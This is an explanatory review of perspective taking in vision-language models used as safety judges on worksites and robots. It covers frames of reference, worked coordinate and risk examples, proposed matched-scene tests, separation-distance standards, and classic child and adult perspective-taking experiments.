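# Do vision-language models take the perspective of the people whose safety they judge?

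## Perspective taking, frames of reference and safety judgements

Perspective taking means working out what another person can see from where they are, and how things look or are positioned from there. Psychologists have tested it in children since the 1950s. It is now a question about AI too, because companies and researchers connect AI models to cameras and ask them whether the people in view are in danger.

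A fixed camera on a building site might film both a worker on foot and a moving truck, but the worker may not see the truck because they have their back to it or are standing behind a stack of pallets. A wrong guess about whether the worker can see the truck can change whether a warning goes out.

### Models as safety judges

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and produces text. One example is Google's robotics model Gemini Robotics ER 2, whose model card lists text, images, video and audio as inputs and text as the only output (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). Such a model judges safety when someone asks it whether a scene or an action is dangerous to a person, or whether to warn or stop.

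Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, had two models judge whether a worker was in danger from an excavator in pictures of construction sites. In 2024, 1,034 workers died in the US construction industry, and 39 percent of those deaths were from transport and contact incidents, which include being struck by vehicles or equipment. The prompt named the worker and the excavator, asked whether the worker was inside the machine's working zone or close enough to it to be struck, and allowed only HAZARD or SAFE as a reply. Zhou subtracted the log-probability the model assigned to SAFE from the one it assigned to HAZARD, and counted a result above zero as an alarm. The prompt concerned only the worker's position, and Zhou labelled a picture hazardous if the worker stood near the excavator and safe if the same worker stood far from it, so a model could get every picture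 right without any idea of what the worker sees.

Robots are the other current use. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the model halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear, though Google tells users in the model card not to rely on it for safety-critical work. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, describe a faster and more flexible system, in which a large model plans the robot's task and writes a short program that runs while the robot moves. About twice a second, the program queries a small vision-language model, for instance to find where a person is in the image. A depth camera turns the answer into a distance, and successive distances show whether the person is approaching. If the program's condition is met, the robot stops. On a real robot, one such check took 0.24 seconds on average, compared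 with 4.3 seconds for a decision by the large model.

A typical message from one of these programs gives a person's distance from the robot as 0.6 metres and their closing speed as 0.3 metres per second. The message would be the same whether the person was mopping backwards towards the robot or watching it as they walked up to it.

### Two levels, each visual and spatial

Psychologists divide perspective taking into two levels. Level 1 is working out whether another person can see something, and level 2 is working out how it looks from their position or which side of them it is on. The standard example of level 2 is a numeral on a table that looks like a 6 from one side and a 9 from the other. *Autistic Adults Show Similar Performance and Sensitivity to Social Cues* gives another example, a cup that is on one person's right and on the left of someone sitting opposite. Children develop level-1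 perspective taking well before level 2.

The cup and the numeral involve different kinds of perspective. *The use of embodied self-rotation for visual and spatial perspective-taking* (Surtees, Apperly and Samson, 2013) distinguishes visual perspectives, which concern what someone experiences, from spatial ones, which concern only where things are in relation to them. If a person closes their eyes, their visual perspective ends but their spatial perspective doesn't change. A book can be to the left of a blind man, or even of a chair.

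Crossing the two distinctions gives four questions about the worker and the truck:

| | Visual | Spatial |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Can the worker see the truck? | Is the truck in front of the worker or behind? |
| Level 2 | Does the worker see the truck's front or its side? | Is the truck on the worker's left or right? |

"In front or behind" is grouped with level 1 and "left or right" with level 2, although both describe location, because people solve them differently. In earlier work, Surtees and colleagues had found that the two level-2 questions get harder as the other person turns away from the viewer's own direction, while questions about visibility and about front and behind do not. People seem to answer the level-1 questions by following a line out from the other person, and the level-2 questions by imagining themselves turned into that person's position.

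Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, applied the same four-way scheme to tests of AI models. They also point out that ordinary speech mixes kinds of perspective taking. When someone across the table asks for "the jar on the left", the listener has to rule out any jar the speaker cannot see and then interpret "left" as the speaker's left.

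Some dispute that level 1 counts as perspective taking. *Spontaneous Perspective Taking in Humans?* argues that taking someone's visual perspective has to mean representing how they see a thing, and that calling anything less a perspective is close to a contradiction. The objection is a serious one in psychology, but it matters little for judging safety, because a correct answer to "can the worker see the truck?" is useful whether it came from imagining the worker's view or from drawing a line on a plan.

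### Frames of reference

"Left" and "in front" only have a definite meaning relative to a set of axes, called a frame of reference. Surtees and colleagues list three kinds. An absolute frame uses something unchanging, such as compass directions, so Birmingham is north of Brussels wherever the speaker stands. A relative frame uses the viewer's position, so a building is "in front of" a statue if it is between the statue and the viewer. An intrinsic frame uses the front and sides of one of the objects being described. If that object is a person, a palace behind them will be in front of them after they turn round.

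Judging the safety of people on camera mainly involves two frames of reference. The camera frame is relative, with left, right, near and far defined as they appear from the camera that took the image. The person-centred frame is intrinsic, with left, right, front and behind defined by the person's body. Even a short sentence can be true in one frame and false in the other. If the truck is nearer to the camera than the worker is, "the truck is in front of the worker" is true in the camera frame whichever way the worker faces, but false in the person-centred frame if the worker's back is to the truck. The truck also has its own front, and someone who warns of a person "in front of the truck" usually means in its path.

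Captions in training data seldom make clear which frame of reference the writer used. *Allocentric Perceiver* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a man facing the camera with a bag beside him. One caption puts the bag to his left and another to his right, and each is correct in its own frame. Wang and colleagues blame this ambiguity for some of the confusion in models.

Many papers use the terms "egocentric" and "allocentric", but the meanings vary, so the reader has to check what each paper means by them. *AlloEgo-VLM* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines egocentric as the observer's viewpoint and allocentric as relative to surrounding objects. In its main example, a sofa faces the observer, and a plant on the left of the picture stands on the sofa's own right, which the paper calls the plant's allocentric position. Wang and colleagues introduce allocentric as world-centred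 and independent of any observer's position, but then apply it to a bartender who asks for "the beer on my right", a request that is egocentric from the bartender's viewpoint.

The terms "camera frame" and "person-centred frame" avoid the problem and also help distinguish two errors. A reference-frame error is an answer that is correct in one frame when the question needed another, such as giving the camera's left for the worker's left. An egocentric error is an answer from one's own view, or the camera's, when the question needed another person's view. The two often occur together, but assuming that the worker can see the truck because the camera can is an egocentric error and not a reference-frame error.

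### The worker and the truck in coordinates

In this example, the camera is at (0,0) on a flat plan, facing north. The first coordinate runs east and the second north. The worker stands at (0,4), straight ahead of the camera, and the truck is at (2,2).

The quantity to work out is the relative bearing: the compass direction from the viewer to the object, minus the viewer's heading. Directions count clockwise from north, a positive result means right and a negative one means left. Anything beyond 90 degrees either way is behind. From the camera, the truck is two units east and two units north, a direction of 45 degrees. The camera's heading is 0, so the truck lies 45 degrees to its right. From the worker, the truck is two units east and two units south, a direction of 135 degrees. What this means for the worker depends on which way they face:

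| Worker faces | Heading | Relative bearing of truck | Where the truck is for the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| South, towards the camera | 180° | 135 − 180 = −45° | Ahead, to the left |
| North, away from the camera | 0° | 135 − 0 = 135° | Behind, to the right |
| East | 90° | 135 − 90 = 45° | Ahead, to the right |
| West | 270° | 135 − 270 = −135° | Behind, to the left |

Only the direction the worker faces changes across the four rows, and the truck stays in the same part of the picture. The angular disparity is the angle between the camera's direction of view and the worker's. It ranges from 0 degrees, when both face the same way, to 180 degrees, when they face opposite ways. It is 180 degrees in the first row, 0 in the second, and 90 in the last two. In those last two rows, the worker faces east or west and the answers are opposite, so disparity measures how far the viewpoint has to turn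 but does not determine the answer by itself. The rule "swap left and right if the person faces the camera" works for the first two rows but not for the last two.

Wang and colleagues reach the same kind of result by moving the axes. Subtracting the worker's position from the truck's gives an offset of (2,−2), which is then measured along the worker's forward and rightward directions. For a worker facing south, the truck is 2 forward and −2 to the right, so it is ahead and on the left. For a worker facing north, it is −2 forward and 2 to the right, so it is behind and on the right.

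Working out how the truck looks to the worker is a further step. Suppose the truck is driving north-west, straight at the worker. If the worker turns to it, they see its front, while the camera, south-west of the truck, films its left side.

Whether a person can see an object depends on its bearing and on whether there is a line of sight, an unblocked straight line from the person's eyes to the object. The worker's line to the truck passes through (1,3), and the camera's passes through (1,1). A tall stack of pallets at (1,3) would therefore hide the truck from the worker but leave it in full view of the camera. If the pallets were at (1,1) instead, they would block the camera's view and the worker would see the truck.

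People also do not always look in the direction their body faces. Suppose a worker's body faces north, their head is turned east, and the truck is to the southeast. The truck is behind their body but only 45 degrees to the right of where they are looking, so it is in view. A judge that infers the worker's heading from their shoulders will get their spatial perspective right but their visual perspective wrong.

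### Seeing, looking, knowing and expecting

Even a perfect line-of-sight calculation gives only what a person can see, not what they are looking at, what they know or what they expect to happen next. A worker with the truck 45 degrees to the left may be reading a drawing on a tablet. A worker with their back to the truck may know it is there because they waved it in a minute ago. And a worker who sees and knows everything relevant so far may still wrongly expect the driver to stop at the barrier.

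Judging what a worker can see, what they know and what they expect takes different kinds of evidence. A single still image with enough depth information can support a judgement about what is visible to the worker, and sometimes about where their eyes are pointed. What the worker knows depends on what happened before the image, so judging it requires earlier video, sound or someone's report. Judging what they expect requires some understanding of what drivers and workers on that site normally do. One example in Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* is a video of a child near an electrical outlet, which the model flags as imminent danger. A child in that position may see the outlet perfectly well but probably doesn't know that it can hurt them.

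Experiments on models have started to distinguish these. In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) showed models a table of numbered blocks, with a partition hiding one block from the director, a figure on the far side. They wrote one question about which blocks the director can see and another about which blocks the director knows are on the table. They also treat what the director's words refer to as a separate question, since people can talk about things they can't see.

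### Prompted and spontaneous use

A model may be able to work out someone's perspective but not do so when it matters. Perspective taking is prompted when the question asks for it, and spontaneous when the model does it unasked because the task needs it.

In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested prompted and unprompted perspective taking separately. They used scenes with small, medium and large blocks, with the large one hidden from the director. In one prompt, they asked the model which blocks the director could see. In a separate prompt, the director asked for the largest block to be moved, and the model had to choose one without being asked what the director could see. The correct choice was the medium block, the largest one visible to the director. Choosing the large block was an egocentric error.

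Guo and colleagues found that asking a model what the director sees changes which block it then chooses, so a test can't ask both questions together and compare the answers. The extra question made correct choices more common in Zhang and colleagues' tests and wrong choices more common in Guo and colleagues' own. A test of whether models take the director's perspective spontaneously therefore has to leave the perspective question out of the prompt.

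Most safety prompts already leave out the person's view. Zhou prompts the model for the worker's position, not for what the worker sees, so if the worker's view did matter in some picture, the model would have to consider it without being prompted. The robot programs of Chen, Zong and colleagues are harder to classify. Their large model generates the questions for the small one, and these could include whether the person is looking at the robot. The small model would then be prompted to consider the person's view, but the large model would have included it without being prompted.

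## How misjudging a person's view would lead to a safety error

No measurements yet show whether a model's mistakes about what people see would get anyone hurt. The argument that they would is that people who notice a hazard usually get out of its way, so a model that misjudges what someone can see will also misjudge how much danger they are in. The probabilities and test scores in the worked examples here are invented.

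### Risk as a product of two chances

Safety engineers already treat awareness as part of risk. The International Organization for Standardization's draft revision of ISO 12100, its general machine-safety standard, defines risk as a combination of the severity and probability of harm (ISO, 2025). The probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event happens, and how well people can avoid the harm. Among the factors that affect avoidance, the draft lists awareness of the risk "by direct observation". This factor was already in the edition in force in 2022, according to Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022).

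A truck does the same damage to a worker who saw it coming as to one who didn't, so severity can be left aside:

risk = chance of a collision course × chance that the worker fails to avoid it

A collision course here means that the worker and the truck would meet if both carried on as they are, so the first factor doesn't include the worker's reaction. *Driver and Pedestrian Mutual Awareness for Path Prediction and Collision Risk Estimation* (Roth, Stapel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that uses a similar split for cars and pedestrians. The system extends both paths in straight lines to calculate how close the car and pedestrian would come, and separately estimates whether the driver and the pedestrian have seen each other. Once a pedestrian has seen the car, the system continues to treat them as aware of it even if they look away. On 93 real encounters, taking the driver's attention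 into account improved the estimates of collision risk.

Suppose the chance of a collision course is 0.5. A worker who is aware of the truck avoids it with a chance of 0.9, and one who is unaware with a chance of 0.2, perhaps by happening to step aside. The risk is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the aware worker and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the unaware one. If the safety judge should warn whenever the risk is above 0.2, it should warn only the unaware worker. Two mistaken judges do something else:

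| Judge | Estimated risk, aware worker | Estimated risk, unaware worker | Warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges awareness correctly | 0.05 | 0.40 | Only the unaware worker |
| Assumes the worker sees what the camera sees | 0.05 | 0.05 | Neither |
| Ignores awareness | 0.225 | 0.225 | Both |

The average of the two true risks is 0.225 when half the workers are aware. If a judge relies on this average, its warnings depend on the share of workers who are aware. If 60 percent of workers on a site are aware, the average falls to 0.19, and the judge stops warning anyone, including the workers with their backs to the truck.

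In some scenes, the right decision is the same whether or not the worker is aware. If the chance of a collision course is only 0.2, the risk is 0.02 for an aware worker and 0.16 for an unaware one, and neither is high enough to justify a warning. With these avoidance figures and this threshold, the worker's view affects the decision only when the chance of a collision course is above 0.25.

The example also wrongly treats seeing and being aware as the same thing. *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018) points out that pedestrians can notice a vehicle in their peripheral vision without turning their heads. They can also hear one. In *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025), people crossed the path of a robotic vehicle, some wearing headphones. For those with headphones, a warning significantly increased the time gap between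 person and vehicle. The vehicle was noisy, and the paper suggests that people without headphones could judge its distance from the sound. If half the workers with their backs to the truck hear it coming, the average risk for that group drops from 0.40 to 0.225, which is only just high enough for a warning.

### Errors to expect

A model that treats people as if they see everything in the camera's view will fail to warn them about hazards they can't see. People install cameras where the view is good, often high up, so a camera is likely to capture hazards that a worker can't see more often than it misses hazards that the worker can see.

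A model can raise a false alarm by ignoring the person's view or by wrongly deciding that they can't see the hazard. A worker guiding a reversing truck with hand signals stands close to it, often in its path, and watches it the whole time. A model that considers only where the worker and truck are would give that worker an unnecessary warning on every delivery.

A model can also warn of a hazard on the wrong side. Suppose a worker facing the camera is reading a tablet while a truck approaches from the right of the picture, which is the worker's left. A model that says "truck on your right" has detected the hazard and warned in time, but the worker looks the wrong way and may step left, towards the truck. If the warning cuts the worker's chance of avoiding the truck from 0.2 to 0.1, the risk rises from 0.40 without a warning to 0.45 with it.

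A model can judge the danger correctly and still give an instruction that fails because the person can't see what it refers to. A worker told to "get behind the yellow barrier" loses time looking for it if a stack of pallets blocks their view, even though the barrier is clearly visible on camera.

A robot that misjudges what a person has seen can move unsafely. According to *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part I* (2020), a person who hasn't seen a vehicle "may just step into the road". A robot that wrongly assumes someone has seen it will therefore expect them to give way when they won't. *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (2026) studied pedestrians and automated shuttles in virtual reality. It found that eye gaze and facts about the situation, such as whether the shuttle was yielding, each improved predictions of where pedestrians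 would walk, and that the two gains barely overlapped.

The person can also be the one who is surprised. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, warn that a robot arm may confuse the operator when it leaves its usual path to keep its distance. They limit how far the arm can stray, regardless of who is watching. If a robot instead swerved freely because it assumed the operator had seen the reason, it would be relying on a guess about the operator's view.

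### A test with matched scenes

An experimenter can test whether a model's warnings depend on what the person can see by showing it pairs of scenes with the same hazard at the same distance, where the person can see the hazard in only one of them. The awareness effect is the warning rate when the person can't see the hazard minus the rate when they can. In the worked example, the correct judge has an awareness effect of 100 percentage points. Both mistaken judges score zero, one because it never warns and the other because it always does, so experimenters need to report both warning rates as well as the difference.

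Góral, Ziarko and colleagues (2025) built pictures on this principle in *Beyond Recognition*, though not to study safety. They photographed a toy figure with a single object in 144 arrangements, changing one thing at a time, such as the way the figure faced. They then asked the model seven questions about each picture, including how many figures it contained, whether the figure could see the object, and which side of the figure the object was on. The model answered each question without seeing the others.

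Safety scenes are harder to match. On the plan in the previous section, pallets at (1,3) hide the truck from the worker. But a truck driving straight at the worker would hit the pallets first, so the pallets change the chance of a collision as well as the view. A hanging plastic sheet would block the view without blocking the truck. Turning the worker's head also works, but the feet have to stay in place because turning the whole body might suggest that the worker is about to walk away.

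In *Collision Risk Assessment via Awareness Estimation Toward Robotic Attendant*, Koide and Miura solved the same problem by giving human volunteers glasses that hid a cardboard box on the floor. They wanted a robot that could accompany people with dementia and warn them only of obstacles they hadn't noticed. Four students made 15 walks and bumped into the box on 10 of them. A program that tracked only their movements and surroundings predicted all 10 collisions from 10 metres away, and wrongly predicted a collision on 2 of the other 5 walks. The test was small, but it shows that an experimenter can hide a hazard from someone without moving the person or the hazard.

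An awareness effect near zero doesn't reveal what went wrong. Two control questions can help: "Is a moving truck heading for the worker?" and "Can the worker see the truck?" They need separate prompts, because, as Guo and colleagues found, asking about a person's view can change what the model does next. The set also needs scenes with a parked truck, as many as there are with a moving one, so that a model answering "yes" to every hazard question gets only half of them right. Four models might then score as follows:

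| Model | Hazard question correct | Visibility question correct | Warns when worker can't see truck | Warns when worker can | Awareness effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 95% | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| B | 52% | 51% | 48% | 47% | 1 point |
| C | 97% | 50% | 6% | 5% | 1 point |
| D | 97% | 95% | 92% | 91% | 1 point |

Model A passes the test. Model B fails at perception. It can't detect whether a truck is coming, so its answers about the worker's view mean little. Model C detects the hazard but always answers that the worker can see it, which is right in half the scenes, so it fails at taking the worker's perspective. Model D correctly answers questions about what the worker can see, but its warnings don't reflect those answers, so it fails to use the worker's perspective unprompted. Better training on viewpoints might help Model C but would do little for Model D.

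D might also just be cautious. If a 5 percent risk is enough for D to warn, it should warn in both scenes, and that would not be an error. To tell caution from neglect of the worker's view, the experimenter can state in the prompt how serious a false alarm is, or replace the yes-or-no answer with a score, as Zhou did by comparing the model's log-probabilities for HAZARD and SAFE. If D takes the worker's view into account, its score should be higher when the worker can't see the truck, even if it warns both times. The experiment also needs enough scenes, because with 100 of each type and warning rates near 50 percent, chance alone can move the awareness effect by about 14 points either way.

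### The case for a distance rule

All of this might be unnecessary if the machine simply keeps far enough away from everyone. Industrial robots already work on that basis. Under a method called speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down or stops to keep a minimum distance from people. The formula for that distance comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. According to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, it became a binding part of the robot standard ISO 10218-2 in 2025. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives it as:

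S<sub>p</sub> = S<sub>h</sub> + S<sub>r</sub> + S<sub>s</sub> + C + Z<sub>d</sub> + Z<sub>r</sub>

S<sub>h</sub> is how far the person can walk before the robot has stopped. S<sub>r</sub> is how far the robot travels while the system reacts, and S<sub>s</sub> is its braking distance. C allows for a body part that reaches in before the sensor detects it, and the two Z terms cover uncertainty about where the person and the robot are.

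*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves at 1.0. The system takes 0.2 seconds to react, and the robot brakes at 2.0 metres per second squared, so it needs another 0.5 seconds to stop. In those 0.7 seconds the person covers 1.12 metres. The robot covers 0.20 metres before braking and 0.25 while braking. Adding 0.33 metres for C and the Z terms gives a required distance of 1.90 metres.

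The formula doesn't depend on what the person sees. It assumes they walk straight at the robot until it stops, as if they would never notice it. This is equivalent to setting their chance of avoiding harm to zero in the risk calculation, so the rule can't miss a danger by overestimating what someone can see. The draft of ISO 12100 is similarly strict. It treats people's training, experience and ability as influences on risk, but doesn't let designers rely on them where a practicable safeguard exists.

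The threshold of 0.2 in the worked example also makes perspective taking look more useful than it is. If warnings always work, that threshold is right only when a collision is five times as bad as a needless warning, and a death is far worse than that. If a collision is more than twenty times as bad, the threshold falls below 0.05 and the judge should warn both workers, whatever they can see.

### What the distance rule costs and leaves out

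One reply is that needless stops reduce how much work a robot gets done. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that stop and restart each time a passer-by strays into a large safety zone. In a 15,000-second simulation by Parma and colleagues, a robot under the standard rule finished 41 laps of its task, while one that predicted the person's movement and could swerve finished 994.

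But neither group needed to know what anyone could see. Parma and colleagues used measurements of how people speed up and slow down. Bajrami and colleagues recorded where people walked at two factories and whether they were working at the robot or just passing. This allowed them to propose cutting the safety distance in one of the robot cells from 1.74 to 1.44 metres, and productivity across the two cells rose by 9 percent on average. Lost production is therefore a weak argument for perspective taking, because information that is easier to collect can recover so much of it.

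A better argument is that false alarms can lead people to ignore later warnings. *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance* (Biswas, Gideon and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 2,033 collision warnings in ordinary driving. For 92 percent of them, observers rated the warning a nuisance or judged a crash unlikely. Drivers who get many such warnings may stop reacting to them or switch them off. The draft of ISO 12100 likewise tells designers to consider that people have a reason to bypass a safety measure that slows production.

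Suppose the worked example covers 100 encounters, half the workers are aware of the truck, and a warning makes an unaware worker as good at avoiding it as an aware one. Without warnings, there are about 22.5 collisions. If the judge warns everyone and everyone listens, there are 5. If false alarms have taught people to ignore one warning in five, there are 8.5. There are also 8.5 if the judge warns only workers it thinks are unaware and they always listen, but it mistakes one unaware worker in five for an aware one. So perspective taking is worthwhile only if the model overlooks unaware people less often than false alarms would make people ignore warnings. Finding out requires measuring both rates on the same site.

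Biswas and colleagues offer some evidence that accounting for a driver's awareness can improve warnings, though they tested a conventional driving system rather than a vision-language model. Their method assumes that drivers who look away believe the car ahead is still going at the speed they last saw. If that car has since slowed down, the system warns them earlier. In tests on recorded driving, this method caught 11 of the 15 cases that needed a warning, while the standard method caught 6. It also gave more false alarms, correctly staying silent in 71 percent of the cases that needed no warning, compared with 84 percent for the standard method.

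The distance rule also depends on being able to stop the hazard. A robot can stop itself, but a camera on a building site may have no control over the truck, and a warning works only if the worker understands it and acts. Other hazards, such as staircases, don't move, so there is nothing to stop. Koide and Miura expect that an attendant robot that announced every obstacle would annoy or overwhelm the person it was meant to help. Even for a robot, stopping isn't always simple. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balance and where it is in its stride, and that it may be walking towards the person. The paper therefore gives its separation distance as a worst-case estimate, not a certified one.

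The robot standard, ISO 10218-2, leaves out many of the places where people propose to use vision-language models. It excludes settings open to the public, service robots, household products, cranes and forklifts, and it doesn't cover the hazards of a robot arm driving around on a mobile platform (ISO, 2025). Wang, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, add that the standards don't specify how a model should recognise from video that a collision is coming, and the models they tested often raised alarms over near misses. A distance in metres also isn't enough for a model to work out which side to name in a warning, or whether the worker can see the barrier they are being told to stand behind.

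An engineer can keep the distance rule for stopping the robot and use the model only for warnings. If the model then wrongly classifies a worker as having seen the robot, it could fail to warn them, but the distance rule would still stop the robot. Bajrami and colleagues similarly kept their camera system out of the robot's safety controls. The system proposes a new safety zone, and an engineer reviews it before anything changes.

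## Experiments with children and adults

Most of the perspective tests that researchers now give to vision-language models began as tests for children. In the best-known test, the Swiss psychologists Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder sat a child in front of a tabletop model of three mountains, one with snow on top, one with a hut and one with a cross. They placed a doll at another side of the table and asked what the doll could see. The child answered by choosing a picture or by building the doll's view from pieces.

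*Picturing perspectives* (Frick, Möhring and Newcombe, 2014) reports that children made many errors on this task up to the age of 9 or 10, often choosing the picture of their own view. Piaget and Inhelder concluded that young children can't coordinate several viewpoints at once.

### Why the three mountains were too hard

Hundreds of studies followed, many of them designed to show that younger children could succeed. The three-mountains task is difficult because the child has to remember how three objects are arranged, work out how the arrangement looks from another side, and match the result to a picture, all while still seeing the room from their own chair.

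Frick and colleagues describe experiments in which 8- and 9-year-olds did much better when the question was changed to ask about one item, as in "if you sat over there, what would be closest to you?" Using fewer objects can also help. When the only object had an obvious front, such as a toy horse, even 3-year-olds were right about 90 percent of the time when asked whether they would see its front, side or back from a given place.

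In 1975, Martin Hughes ran an experiment without pictures. He asked children between three and a half and five to hide a boy doll from two policeman dolls among crossed walls, and 90 percent got it right. But a child can solve this by following a line from each policeman to the boy. The result shows that preschoolers know who can see whom, which is less than Piaget and Inhelder's task required.

Frick and colleagues simplified the task but kept the hard part, the change of viewpoint. They showed 80 children photographs of a toy photographer pointing a camera at one, two or four objects, and asked which of four pictures the photographer had taken. The photographer faced the same way as the child, at 90 degrees to the child or in the opposite direction, with six trials at each angle.

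| Age | Mean correct | Children above chance, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 2 |
| 5 | 39% | 3 |
| 6 | 50% | 9 |
| 7 | 51% | 9 |
| 8 | 76% | 14 |

The 4-year-olds' score of 35 percent does not show that they understood the photographer's view. Children would score 25 percent by guessing and 33 percent by always choosing their own view, which is correct whenever the photographer faces the same way as they do. On the trials that required a change of viewpoint, the 4-year-olds got only 9 to 31 percent right. Across all ages, boys chose their own view on 64 percent of these trials and girls on 51 percent, at least twice the rate expected from guessing. Even among 8-year-olds, individual scores ranged from 39 to 100 percent.

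### The card and the turtle

The American psychologist John Flavell and his colleagues distinguished level 1 from level 2 and tested each with a single piece of card.

The level 1 task uses a card with a dog on one side and a cat on the other. *The eyes know it*, a study of toddlers that reused the task, describes the procedure. The experimenter shows the child both sides and has the child name both animals, then holds the card upright between the two of them and asks, "Now, what animal can you see?" and "What animal can I see on my side?" The experimenter then turns the card around and repeats the questions. Children get a point each time they name the animal facing the experimenter. Surtees and colleagues note in their review of the early work that three-year-olds can do this.

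The level-2 card shows a turtle and lies flat on the table, with the child and the experimenter on opposite sides. Children under 4 can say that the turtle is standing on its feet, or that it is lying on its back after the experimenter turns the drawing around, but they can't say how it looks to the experimenter. *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* reports that children succeed on that question at around 4 years.

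A child could pass both tasks without imagining anyone else's view. One task has only two animals, so the child can always answer correctly by naming the one they can't see. In the turtle task, the two people face each other across a table, so the child can give the opposite of how the turtle looks to them. Failures are more informative than passes, since 3-year-olds get the turtle task wrong even though this easy rule would give the right answer.

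The age at which children pass also depends on what they have to do. *Neural correlates involved in perspective-taking in early childhood* cites an experiment in which an adult looked for an object that the child could see but she couldn't. Children took her view into account when helping her at 24 months, but not at 18 months. Other researchers have found signs of level-1 understanding at 14 months. These experiments are early evidence of spontaneous perspective-taking, because nobody asked the toddlers what the adult could see.

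### Timing adults at different angles

Adults rarely get questions about another person's perspective wrong, so psychologists time their answers. If one kind of question takes longer to answer the further the other person is turned, people are probably using an extra mental step.

*Similarities and differences in visual and spatial perspective-taking processes* (Surtees, Apperly and Samson, 2013) builds on a 2006 experiment by Michelon and Zacks. In that experiment, adults looked at pictures of a doll among objects and judged either whether the doll could see an object or whether the object was on the doll's left or right. Left-or-right judgments took steadily longer as the angle between the doll's viewpoint and the adult's own grew. Visibility judgments didn't slow with the angle, but they took longer when the object was further from the doll. Michelon and Zacks took these results as evidence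 that people judge visibility by tracing the doll's line of sight, and left and right by mentally rotating themselves into the doll's position.

Those two questions differ in level, but one is also visual and the other spatial. Surtees and colleagues separated the two differences by testing 64 students on four questions, 16 students to each. The pictures showed a seated figure beside a cube with a 4, 6, 7 or 9 on it, with the figure turned 0, 60, 120 or 180 degrees from the camera's direction. One group judged whether the figure could see the numeral, a second whether it was in front of or behind the figure, a third which number it looked like from where the figure sat, and a fourth whether it was on the figure's left or right. Each student completed 256 trials. In each trial, they saw a cue, such as "in front", then a picture, and pressed a button to say whether the two matched.

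Only the number and left-or-right questions got harder as disparity increased, so level 2 questions require the extra work, whether they are visual or spatial.

The delay is large enough to matter to someone in a hurry. In *Monkey Do, Monkey See?*, a later experiment with a human figure, people took 630 milliseconds to answer when they saw the figure from behind. They took about 100 milliseconds longer when it was turned to either side and 283 milliseconds longer when it faced them, so the second quarter-turn added more time than the first.

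There is also good evidence that people use a sense of their own body to take another person's perspective. In the experiments on self-rotation that Surtees and colleagues published the same year, students sat in a swivel chair and turned their bodies about 60 degrees to one side before each picture. A chin rest kept their heads still, so what they saw didn't change. They found the task easier when they had turned the same way as the figure on the screen. The effect was stronger for judging left and right than for reading the numeral, but appeared in both.

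### Interference from what an avatar sees

Participants in all those experiments had to report the other person's view. *Seeing it their way* (Samson, Apperly and colleagues, 2010) tested whether adults work out another person's view even when doing so hinders them.

Their pictures showed a room with red discs on one or two walls and an avatar, a computer-drawn person, standing in the middle and facing left or right. The avatar faced all the discs in half the trials and had its back to some of them in the rest, so that the participant might see three discs and the avatar only two. Before each picture, the participant saw the word "you", "he" or "she" and then a digit. The participant had to say whether the digit matched the number of discs visible to the participant or the avatar, whichever the word referred to.

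In the first experiment, the two kinds of question were mixed together. In the second they came in separate blocks, so participants knew in advance that they could ignore the avatar. Each experiment had 16 participants. Their average times, in milliseconds, were:

| Experiment and question | Both see the same discs | Avatar sees fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, avatar's view | 605 | 713 |
| Mixed, own view | 643 | 691 |
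| Separate blocks, avatar's view | 563 | 659 |
| Separate blocks, own view | 564 | 601 |

People were slower to judge how many discs the avatar saw when they saw a different number themselves, an effect called egocentric interference. More surprisingly, they were also slower to count the discs they saw themselves when the avatar saw a different number, by 48 milliseconds in the first experiment and 37 in the second. In the first experiment, errors across both kinds of question also rose from 1 percent to 7.3 percent when the two views differed. The avatar's view still interfered in a third experiment, which asked participants only about their own view. Samson and colleagues concluded that adults compute what other people see quickly and without meaning to.

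If that is right, it applies only to level 1. Surtees, Samson and Apperly (2016), in *Unintentional perspective-taking calculates whether something is seen*, found that people unintentionally process whether another person sees a thing, but not how it looks to that person.

### Another person's view, or just a pointer?

Many researchers have repeated the disc result, but they disagree about what causes it. The rival explanation is that the avatar draws the viewer's attention the way an arrow would, without the viewer having to work out what the avatar sees. If the avatar faces the left wall, the viewer counts the two discs there first and then takes a moment longer to get to three.

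The two explanations make different predictions. If attention alone explains the interference, an arrow should slow people down as much as the avatar does, and so should a figure that faces the discs but can't see them. *Age of avatar modulates the altercentric bias in a visual perspective-taking task* summarizes tests in which researchers replaced the avatar with an arrow, a lamp or a wall, or blocked its view with opaque goggles or a barrier. The interference shrank in some tests and stayed about the same in others.

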